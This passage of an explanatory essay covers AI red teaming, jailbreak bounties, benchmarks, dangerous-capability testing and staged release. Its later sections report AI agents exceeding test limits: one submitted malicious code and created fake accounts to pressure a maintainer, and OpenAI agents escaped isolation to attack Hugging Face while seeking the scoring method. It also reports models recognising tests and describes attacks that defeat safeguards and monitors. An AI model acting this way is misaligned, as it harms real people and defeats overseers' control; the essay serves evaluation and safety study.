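where r is the estimated probability that the answer is offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. A penalty discouraged the questioner from straying too far from its original habits. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of answers were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the questioner had found one productive theme (what would you do if you were invisible?) and kept to it. A stronger penalty brought back variety at the cost of fewer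 hits. A developer needs both kinds of search, since a single theme repeated thousands of times reveals roughly one fault.

The same half-million questions also showed that the chatbot leaked training data, with 1,709 answers repeating at least 13 consecutive words from it. In a separate run of 100,000 questions about phone numbers, the chatbot gave a number in 3,206 answers, including real helplines in the wrong context and some private mobile numbers. Some of the findings showed developers what to fix. For example, an offensive joke that the chatbot often told appeared 546 times in the training data, and a developer could delete it there.

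Perez and colleagues compared their automated attacks with an earlier set by paid people. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive answers, 37 did not occur in the human set. But the method can find only the harms its classifier can detect. A classifier trained to detect insults, for example, will miss a polite falsehood. The researchers recommended using automation to supplement human testers.

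### Two products of 2022

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's system for making pictures from written descriptions, shows how a red team could let researchers look for harms earlier. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to attack the system in February, before anyone else had access. By contrast, scholars were looking for bias in GPT-3 while companies were already using it commercially.

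The red team's main recommendations included giving only trusted users access at first. OpenAI agreed and started with about 400 people, for non-commercial use, before widening access from May. The testers also found a class of descriptions that got past the filters against sexual images. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened those filters before launch.

Bias was harder to fix. OpenAI's own risk document showed that requests for pictures of lawyers or flight attendants produced stereotypes. When its researchers removed sexual images from the training data, partly to protect women, the model drew fewer women overall. The red team influenced who got access to the system and what the filters caught, but OpenAI launched the preview with the bias documented and unsolved. Some months later, the company began to adjust how the system handled descriptions that left out race and gender.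 OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users in an internal evaluation were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

The release of Galactica, Meta's language model for science, went worse. The model was trained on material that included 48 million papers, and Meta advertised that it could summarise research, solve problems and write encyclopedia articles. Meta put a demo online in November 2022 and withdrew it three days later, after scientists found that it produced nonsense that sounded authoritative and read like a paper. Michael Black warned in posts quoted by Silicon Republic that such text would slip into real submissions and be hard to detect.

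Meta had run Galactica through fixed tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness, where it did better than comparable models. A year later Joelle Pineau, who led the company's AI research, told VentureBeat for *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that it also made up less than other models did. That may well be true, but the public still found faults in the demo, in effect red-teaming it for free. A few dozen scientists would probably have reported the same faults in private if they had tried it for an afternoon before release.

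It is less clear that a red team's report would have stopped the launch. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced false statements, and it became one of the fastest-growing services ever. OpenAI described this weakness in its announcement and did not present ChatGPT as an authority on science. Pineau said that Meta had misjudged people's expectations and had published no guide to responsible use. A red team can supply the facts for such a guide, but someone at the company has to decide to write it.

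### What a search can and cannot establish

The case for red teaming is that it finds faults nobody had thought to test for. The crowdworkers' success against the prompted models is one example. In a later example, red teamers discovered before launch that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which no standard benchmark would have tested for.

Red teaming can't show that no faults remain. Suppose a developer puts n randomly chosen questions to a model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. With half a million questions, the limit is six failures per million. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could still fail 600 times a day. This is the favourable case, because attackers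 do not choose their questions at random and need only one that works.

What red teaming finds also depends on who does it. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers made about 80% of the attacks. Some reused the same template again and again, which made sense for people paid by the task. None of the attacks tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, and when workers asked for dangerous chemistry, the researchers could not tell whether the workers knew enough to judge the answers. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that is missing from the data.

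Defenders of the method reply that these are reasons to recruit better. OpenAI's use of specialists addresses the gap in expertise, and automation improves coverage. Perez and colleagues add that an internal team has advantages over an attacker, since it can see the training data, send as many questions as its computers allow, and start earlier. These replies seem right, but they support red teaming as a way to find and repair faults, not as proof that a model is safe. Michael Feffer and colleagues made a similar point in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024). They found that organisations used the term for very different exercises, and warned that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre.

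### Harm to testers, help to attackers

Red teaming means reading, and sometimes writing, vile things for hours. Anthropic warned people what to expect, let them choose their own topics, and gave reviewers a preview so that they could skip a conversation. It paid the reviewers by the hour and kept in touch with them through a shared chat channel. In a survey, they rated how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because it comes from 49 responses by 15 paid reviewers who could choose whether to answer and were in regular contact with the researchers. Automated attacks reduce people's exposure to such material, but someone still has to check what the classifier flags.

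Deciding whether to publish the attacks is harder. Anthropic released its whole set after removing what looked like personal information. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic listed three objections to the release: someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model, attackers could learn about weaknesses in products already on sale, and critics could pick out embarrassing examples. The second objection is stronger because attacks often work on more than one model.

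But few groups could afford to collect such data, and publishing it would let others build filters and study attacks. Withholding it also would not have stopped a determined person from making a harmful model. In June 2022 an independent researcher had trained one on public posts from a notoriously racist message board. The Anthropic team decided to publish, but was uneasy about having made the decision largely alone and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. One partial answer, from computer security, is to tell the developer first and publish after the repair. That works less well for a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies.

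### How much effort a serious fault now takes

Bug bounties have since become a regular way to test safeguards, particularly those against help with biological and chemical weapons. Testers usually have to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question. Because the bounties pay for success and not for the number of attempts, testers have no reason to fill in templates.

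*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a red-teaming exercise on a model with separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one. But that version refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then put a more usable version online as a public challenge with eight levels. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight within days, one of them with a universal jailbreak (a single method that works across all the levels), and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

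The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They found such jailbreaks in every system they tested.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 35% success rate of 2022, because the crowdworkers only had to make an assistant say something bad, while bounty hunters have to extract detailed help in one of the fields that developers guard most closely. The figures do show that getting such help, which once took a layperson an afternoon, now takes hours or weeks of skilled work, although seven hours is still not much for a determined group.

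Automation has made some defences look weaker than their makers believed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a competition with over 500 entrants beat every defence they faced. In 2026, researchers at the UK institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The attack triggered many flags before it succeeded, so a company that watches for repeated attempts has a chance of stopping it.

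All this work concerns what users could do with a released model, but by 2026 some of the most serious faults were in the developers' own systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside testers, who mostly reach a model through an API before launch, cannot see these faults. In March 2026 one employee of METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

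OpenAI had not hosted such an assessment before its agents escaped their restrictions during an internal test that summer and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a developer's systems change too fast for occasional visits.

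## Do tests show what a model will do in use?

Red teamers find faults, but each team searches in its own way, so their findings can't show which of two models is safer. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In February 2022 Ganguli and colleagues called for open-source tools that could run a very broad range of tests, and for others that would search for abilities nobody had thought to test. They wanted research funders to pay people to build and criticise such tools.

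A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explained why existing benchmarks had been of limited help to a company with customers. In OpenAI's view, some tests were too narrow, measuring only gender bias about jobs, for example, while others were too broad and put every kind of harm under "toxicity". They tended not to account for who was using the model and for what. Many used multiple-choice questions, although customers wanted the models to write, and the prompts did not resemble real requests. The tests also missed kinds of content, such as erotica, that OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse.

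OpenAI said that academics rarely design tests to guide a product. It built its own measures of toxicity and classifiers for content such as hate speech and self-harm. A company can check its own product this way, but comparing products requires tests that everyone can run.

### BIG-Bench and the evaluation harness

BIG-Bench, the collection of tasks behind many of the supposed jumps in ability, was an attempt to test for abilities beyond those already known. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), its creators thought that earlier benchmarks mostly covered things people already knew language models could do, and so could not reveal anything unexpected. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by a BIG-Bench contributor, reports that the collection has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Human experts also attempted the tasks, and at first did much better than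 the models.

That lead did not last. Researchers had picked out 23 difficult tasks as BIG-Bench Hard, and by early 2025 the best models scored over 90% on them. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) note in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that developers then stopped reporting these scores. Some of the tasks were easier than they looked. Eight had only two possible answers, and in one about geometric shapes, every drawing made with three line commands was a triangle, so a model could count the commands instead of working out the shape.

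Kazemi's team at Google replaced all 23 tasks. On the new set, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model averaged 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which a few low scores pull down sharply. For example, scores of 90% and 10% have a harmonic mean of 18% but an ordinary average of 50%.

A more basic problem is that two people can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is software that addresses this by running any benchmark on any model with recorded settings. The user chooses the benchmark. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the settings matter by putting the same school science questions to several models in two common formats. One format shows the model a list of lettered options, while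 the other omits the list and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. With the lettered list, the score of Mistral-7B, a small model, rose from 50% to 72%, while that of Falcon-7B, another small model, fell from 40% to 26%.

A developer can therefore make itself look good by choosing the format that suits its model. The harness lets other people see which format a researcher used and repeat the test, but it can't establish which format is fairest.

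### HELM

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published the most thorough answer to the call for broader testing, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), in November 2022. They first listed what people might use a language model for and what they might want from it. Each use, which they called a scenario, combined a task, a type of text and a language, such as summarising news articles in English. They chose 16 core scenarios and tried to apply seven kinds of measurement to each.

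| Measurement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answers are right |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the input contains changes such as typing errors |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the input changes in ways linked to social groups, such as dialect |
| Bias | Stereotypes and uneven treatment of groups in the output |
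| Toxicity | Rude or hateful output |
| Efficiency | The time and computing resources the model needs |

The team tested 98 of the 112 possible combinations of 16 scenarios and seven measurements. It used another 26 scenarios to examine particular abilities and risks more closely, including disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Before then, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, or about three, often obtained under different conditions. HELM raised this to 96%. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had no evaluation datasets in common, and some commercial models had no published results at all. The testing took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in API fees and about 19,500 hours of GPU time, which a well-funded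 university could afford but few independent researchers could.

The rankings are now out of date, but several findings show why accuracy alone was a poor guide. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but 38.9% after the researchers introduced small changes such as typing errors. Meta's OPT predicted tweets in African American English much less well than tweets in White English, needing about 40% more bits to encode them. In a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices.

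HELM addressed some of OpenAI's complaints. It measured toxicity while models did ordinary tasks and found little. It found much more when the prompt was itself toxic, which supports OpenAI's point about context. However, nine of the 16 core scenarios were question answering, and all were in English. The standard prompt also included five worked examples, whereas people just typed what they wanted when ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of that month. Liang and colleagues listed the gaps themselves and intended HELM to keep changing.

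### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark stops being useful for comparison once all the best models get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this "saturation" in 60 language benchmarks with the index

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. When the gap is zero, S is 1. By this measure nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones.

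That proportion depends heavily on the formula for uncertainty. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the top scores range from 90% to 92%. The usual error formula uses all 10,000 questions and gives an S of almost zero. The researchers instead used the square root of the number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. This gives an S of about 0.78, which they class as high saturation. Switching formulas moved most benchmarks into a different class but barely changed their order. A wide margin of error is still reasonable, because a new prompt format can shift a score by 20 points.

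Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks written by experts lasted longer, while keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference. The evidence on secrecy is weak, since only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Secrecy is also meant to stop models from training on the answers. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers built "cheating" models by deliberately training them on the public test questions from a ten-scenario version of HELM. A developer can do the same by accident when collecting training text from the web. The HELM team said it had only a limited understanding of how much this had affected its own results.

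### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many such doubts by publishing what they know. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document listing a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. System cards came later and cover the whole product, including its filters. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers had adopted both unevenly and that most organisations still did not list likely misuses systematically.

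Since 2023, a Stanford-led group has scored companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the number of their users.

| Edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) found that companies readily described what their models could do. Only two of the ten companies assessed demonstrated any limitations, and none offered an independent or repeatable check that its safeguards worked.

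*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the gains of 2024 had largely disappeared. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall in the average reflects new questions and new companies, and for six companies the researchers had to gather the information themselves. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

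By then, companies were publishing many test results, but usually with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the benchmarks. The index measures openness, so a company could score highly by fully describing an unsafe model. A low score still means that outsiders can't check many of the company's claims.

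### Tests for dangerous abilities

HELM was designed to measure how well a model usually performs, but a government worried about terrorism needs to know the most a model could do to help a determined attacker. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed tests for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished whether a model has a dangerous ability from whether it would use that ability harmfully of its own accord, which they called alignment.

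Their list of dangerous abilities includes hacking, deception, manipulation, helping people acquire weapons, building other AI systems, and copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. It also includes telling a test from real use, because a model that can tell them apart could behave differently in each. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or its alignment fails. A worrying result should delay a planned training run or pause one under way.

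The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this kind of testing since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 leading systems in about two years, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. AISI tests models before and after release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The United States set up a similar institute, and in late 2024 the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

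What these and other outside testers can find out depends on what the developer lets them see.

| What the tester wants to know | What the tester needs | What the tester usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model does on a standard benchmark | The probability it gives to each answer, and details of any overlap with the training data | Many APIs hide the probabilities, and companies say little about the overlap |
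| What the model could do for a skilled attacker | A version without safeguards | Some testers get one |
| Whether the developer could control the model internally | Staff, documents and live systems | API access, apart from two short visits in 2026 |

Charnock and colleagues want developers to give outside inspectors access like an employee's, and to explain why whenever they refuse a request. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power and banking. Developers worry that inspectors would learn trade secrets or uncover something embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

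### From ability to harm

Even testers with full access to a model learn only what it can do under test conditions, and it may make less difference in actual use. For example, a model can answer hard questions about viruses, but a beginner with those answers may still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

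This is good evidence that a high score on written questions does not translate directly into practical skill, but weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. If the groups were equal in size and 10% of people without AI had finished the tasks, about 22% of those with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. A doubling of the success rate could therefore have gone undetected. The trial also tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it can't settle what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026. Trials like this take months, and developers release new models faster than that.

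### When a model suspects a test

The ability that worried Shevlane and colleagues in 2023 is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested need not act differently. Anthropic has looked inside the network for signs that it does, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the results. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for not estimating whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

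If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testers can greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, testers will measure a rate of about 0.14%, roughly a seventh of the rate in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that test awareness is more widespread than the company believes.

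In July 2026 a test at AISI showed that the opposite error is also possible. AISI asked Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and gave it the internet access a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

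Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise developers not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation on the grounds that the model "knew" nothing was real. The original incident supports this advice, since the people in it were real.

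### Harm during the test

The 2022 proposals assumed that mistakes made in testing before release would do no harm. That was reasonable for models that only produced text, but AI agents can act on other computers. The agent tested at AISI reached the outside world before the testers stopped it.

In a more serious case the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, also during a cybersecurity test. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. California has since sued the company over the incident.

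AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. After these changes, AISI resumed most of its work in the autumn. The precautions are clearly necessary, but AISI had allowed internet access to make the tests realistic. A closed environment gives less information about what a model would do on the open internet, and may also give the model more clues that it is in a test.

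### Which hopes survive

The hope for shared, open tools has held up best. Anyone can now run the same benchmark on many models and check a company's figures, as long as somebody keeps writing harder questions. Fixed benchmarks have been much less useful for finding abilities or habits that nobody was looking for. AISI was measuring how well Mythos 5 could hack when it learned that the model would attack strangers.

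The hope that good test results before release would show how a model behaves afterwards has held up worst. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it and probably sometimes will. When a model behaves well, it may be safe, but the testers may also have missed the right question, or the model may have recognised the test. Shevlane and colleagues expected some of this in 2023. They wanted testing to continue after release because users would find new ways to use a model and developers would keep changing it. They also wanted developers to widen access only as the evidence of safety grew.

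## Should a model be released in stages?

Tests before release can't show how a model will behave in public, so a developer can release it in stages, starting with a small group of users and studying the results before each expansion of access. It might publish small versions of a model before large ones, admit a few hundred users before a few million, or forbid riskier uses until its safeguards improve. The developer can decide when to take the next step based on a schedule, a test result or how much misuse it has seen so far.

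If a developer releases a model through an API, it can reverse a stage of the release by closing accounts. It can't do this with an open-weight release, because it can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release famous in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse.

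| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | First report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

Researchers could use the May samples to train software to detect GPT-2's writing, six months before the largest version came out. OpenAI also let four research institutions study the larger versions early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin measured how well software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people.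 Its results suggested that each increase in size did less than the one before to make the text harder for people to spot, which made the largest version less worrying.

Meanwhile, OpenAI staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. The staff found no large-scale misuse and only a few explicit plans for it. They could learn much less about governments and sophisticated criminals, who rarely plan in public.

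Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and her colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because OpenAI had already described the method and motivated people could repeat it.

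### Was the caution a mistake?

A precaution against an unlikely harm will usually look unnecessary afterwards. No disaster followed the full release of GPT-2, and critics have cited it ever since as a false alarm. But suppose that in early 2019 someone thought the model was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a dangerous model had a 20% chance of causing visible harm within a year. After a year without harm, that person should lower their estimate of the chance that it was dangerous only from 50% to about 44%.

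The critics have a better argument based on OpenAI's monitoring. The company spent months looking for a particular kind of misuse it had predicted, and the only people it found discussing it seemed unable to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of this discussion. Withholding a model signals that it is powerful, which can attract both attackers and customers.

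The delay also meant that people already using the smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry had to wait up to nine months for better ones. That drawback seems modest, and so does the protection, since anyone skilled enough to do serious damage could probably have copied the model. The best defence of the delay is that OpenAI learned something from it while doing little harm. OpenAI also recognized that waiting could not remove the danger of somebody building an easy public interface for producing text in bulk, and it opened such an interface itself seven months later.

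### Waiting lists

The GPT-3 API began as a private beta with a waiting list for developers, and OpenAI reviewed the applications they built before launch. In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries, saying that better safeguards had made this possible.

DALL-E 2 went through the same steps faster. OpenAI barred the first users from commercial use and from sharing realistic faces. From May 2022 it added up to 1,000 people a week. It reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or shared. In July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list and allowed commercial use, and on 28 September it opened sign-up to everyone. About five weeks before that, Stability AI had published the weights of a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion, so much of the capability that OpenAI had restricted was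 already free to download.

In each case OpenAI decided when it had enough evidence to move to the next stage. Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2022 that each stage should depend on conditions, such as the results of safety tests or whether similar models were public. If a developer announces its conditions in advance, outsiders can check whether it has kept to them. OpenAI had said that misuse of GPT-2 would affect the timing of later releases, but it had not set a level of misuse that would stop them.

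A good result from an early stage can also be misleading. If one user in 10,000 would do something seriously harmful with an image generator, a preview with 400 randomly chosen users has only a 4% chance of including one of them. The real chance is lower, because developers choose people they trust for the preview. Among 1.5 million users, there would be about 150 such people. Staging by size has a similar weakness, since an ability such as GPT-3's three-digit addition can be nearly absent in one version and strong in the next.

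### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Nobody was sure what the public should do with the extra time provided by GPT-2's staged release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview for a more definite purpose, which was to let the people who maintain software learn of flaws and repair them before attackers could use them to break in. The model had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

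Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and offered up to $100 million of free use. One of the first flaws the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

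On 22 May Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. The total of 10,000 deserves more caution. Anthropic was also scanning open-source software, and when experts checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious there, they found that about 91% were real but only 62% were serious. Anthropic did not explain how its partners had rated theirs.

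Few of the open-source flaws had been repaired by then. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold them, since publishing a flaw before its repair helps attackers. By convention, a finder waits up to 90 days before publishing details, or about 45 days after a repair comes out. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that the details haven't been altered but doesn't show how serious the flaw is.

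### What is a head start worth?

The benefit of withholding such a model is whatever defenders repair before attackers get an equal one. A simple estimate is

repairs in time = r × (L − d)

where r is the number of repairs per month, L is the head start in months, and d is the time a repair takes to reach users. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. Adding the customary 45 days for users to install the repair makes d about two months, so a head start shorter than that achieves almost nothing.

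Anthropic's dashboard of open-source flaws gives a rough value for r. On 22 May, it listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 repaired (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). That is 532 repairs in 164 days, or about 100 a month.

The pace of repairs may have increased. Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 202 repairs in Anthropic's records. If its count is comparable with the dashboard's, about 430 of the 629 repairs came in roughly the last two months, or about 200 a month.

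It is less clear how long the head start lasts. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate covers general ability, and the gap in hacking ability may be wider.

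Attackers also benefit from falling prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If this rate holds for hacking, an attack that costs $20,000 in computing today would cost about $5,500 in six months and $1,500 in a year.

| Head start | Repairs in time at 100 a month | Repairs in time at 200 a month | Fall in the cost of the same ability |
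|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100 | 200 | 1.9-fold |
| 6 months | 400 | 800 | 3.6-fold |
| 12 months | 1,000 | 2,000 | 13-fold |

Because of the two-month lag, doubling the head start from three months to six quadruples the benefit. But even the best result in the table is well below the 4,458 reported flaws that still had no known repair in November. Between May and November, Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every one that maintainers repaired. Some of the reports were false alarms, because many went to maintainers without an independent check. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

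The table understates the benefit in one respect because it omits repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products. It also counts all flaws equally, although one repair in software that runs on a billion devices may matter more than hundreds elsewhere. But a repair improves security only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw.

Extra time helps only to the extent that people can use it to repair flaws, and the evidence here favours wide access to somewhat weaker tools. In May Anthropic began selling a product that uses Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to find flaws and propose repairs. Customers repaired over 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. By then, maintainers had repaired 97 of the open-source flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs often depend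 on volunteers. Giving those volunteers money and staff might therefore have improved security more than several extra weeks of secrecy.

### Did attackers need Mythos?

All these calculations depend on attackers not already being able to find the same flaws with other models. Aisle, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, tested whether they could soon after the announcement. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight spotted it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

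The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model gave the full explanation, while another labelled the code safe. Aisle also tested six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one correctly identified the flaw as fixed every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that labels all code dangerous will catch every real flaw, but it will also give its user a very large number of false alarms.

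The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the researchers had told the models which code to examine and what kinds of fault to look for. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show that small models can find and exploit a flaw from start to finish.

AISLE's later *System Over Model* answers part of this objection. It describes a program that has small models search an entire codebase without a person choosing the code first. The program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, and also found new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post by an independent researcher, also reports replicating Mythos findings with ordinary commercial models and a specialised workflow.

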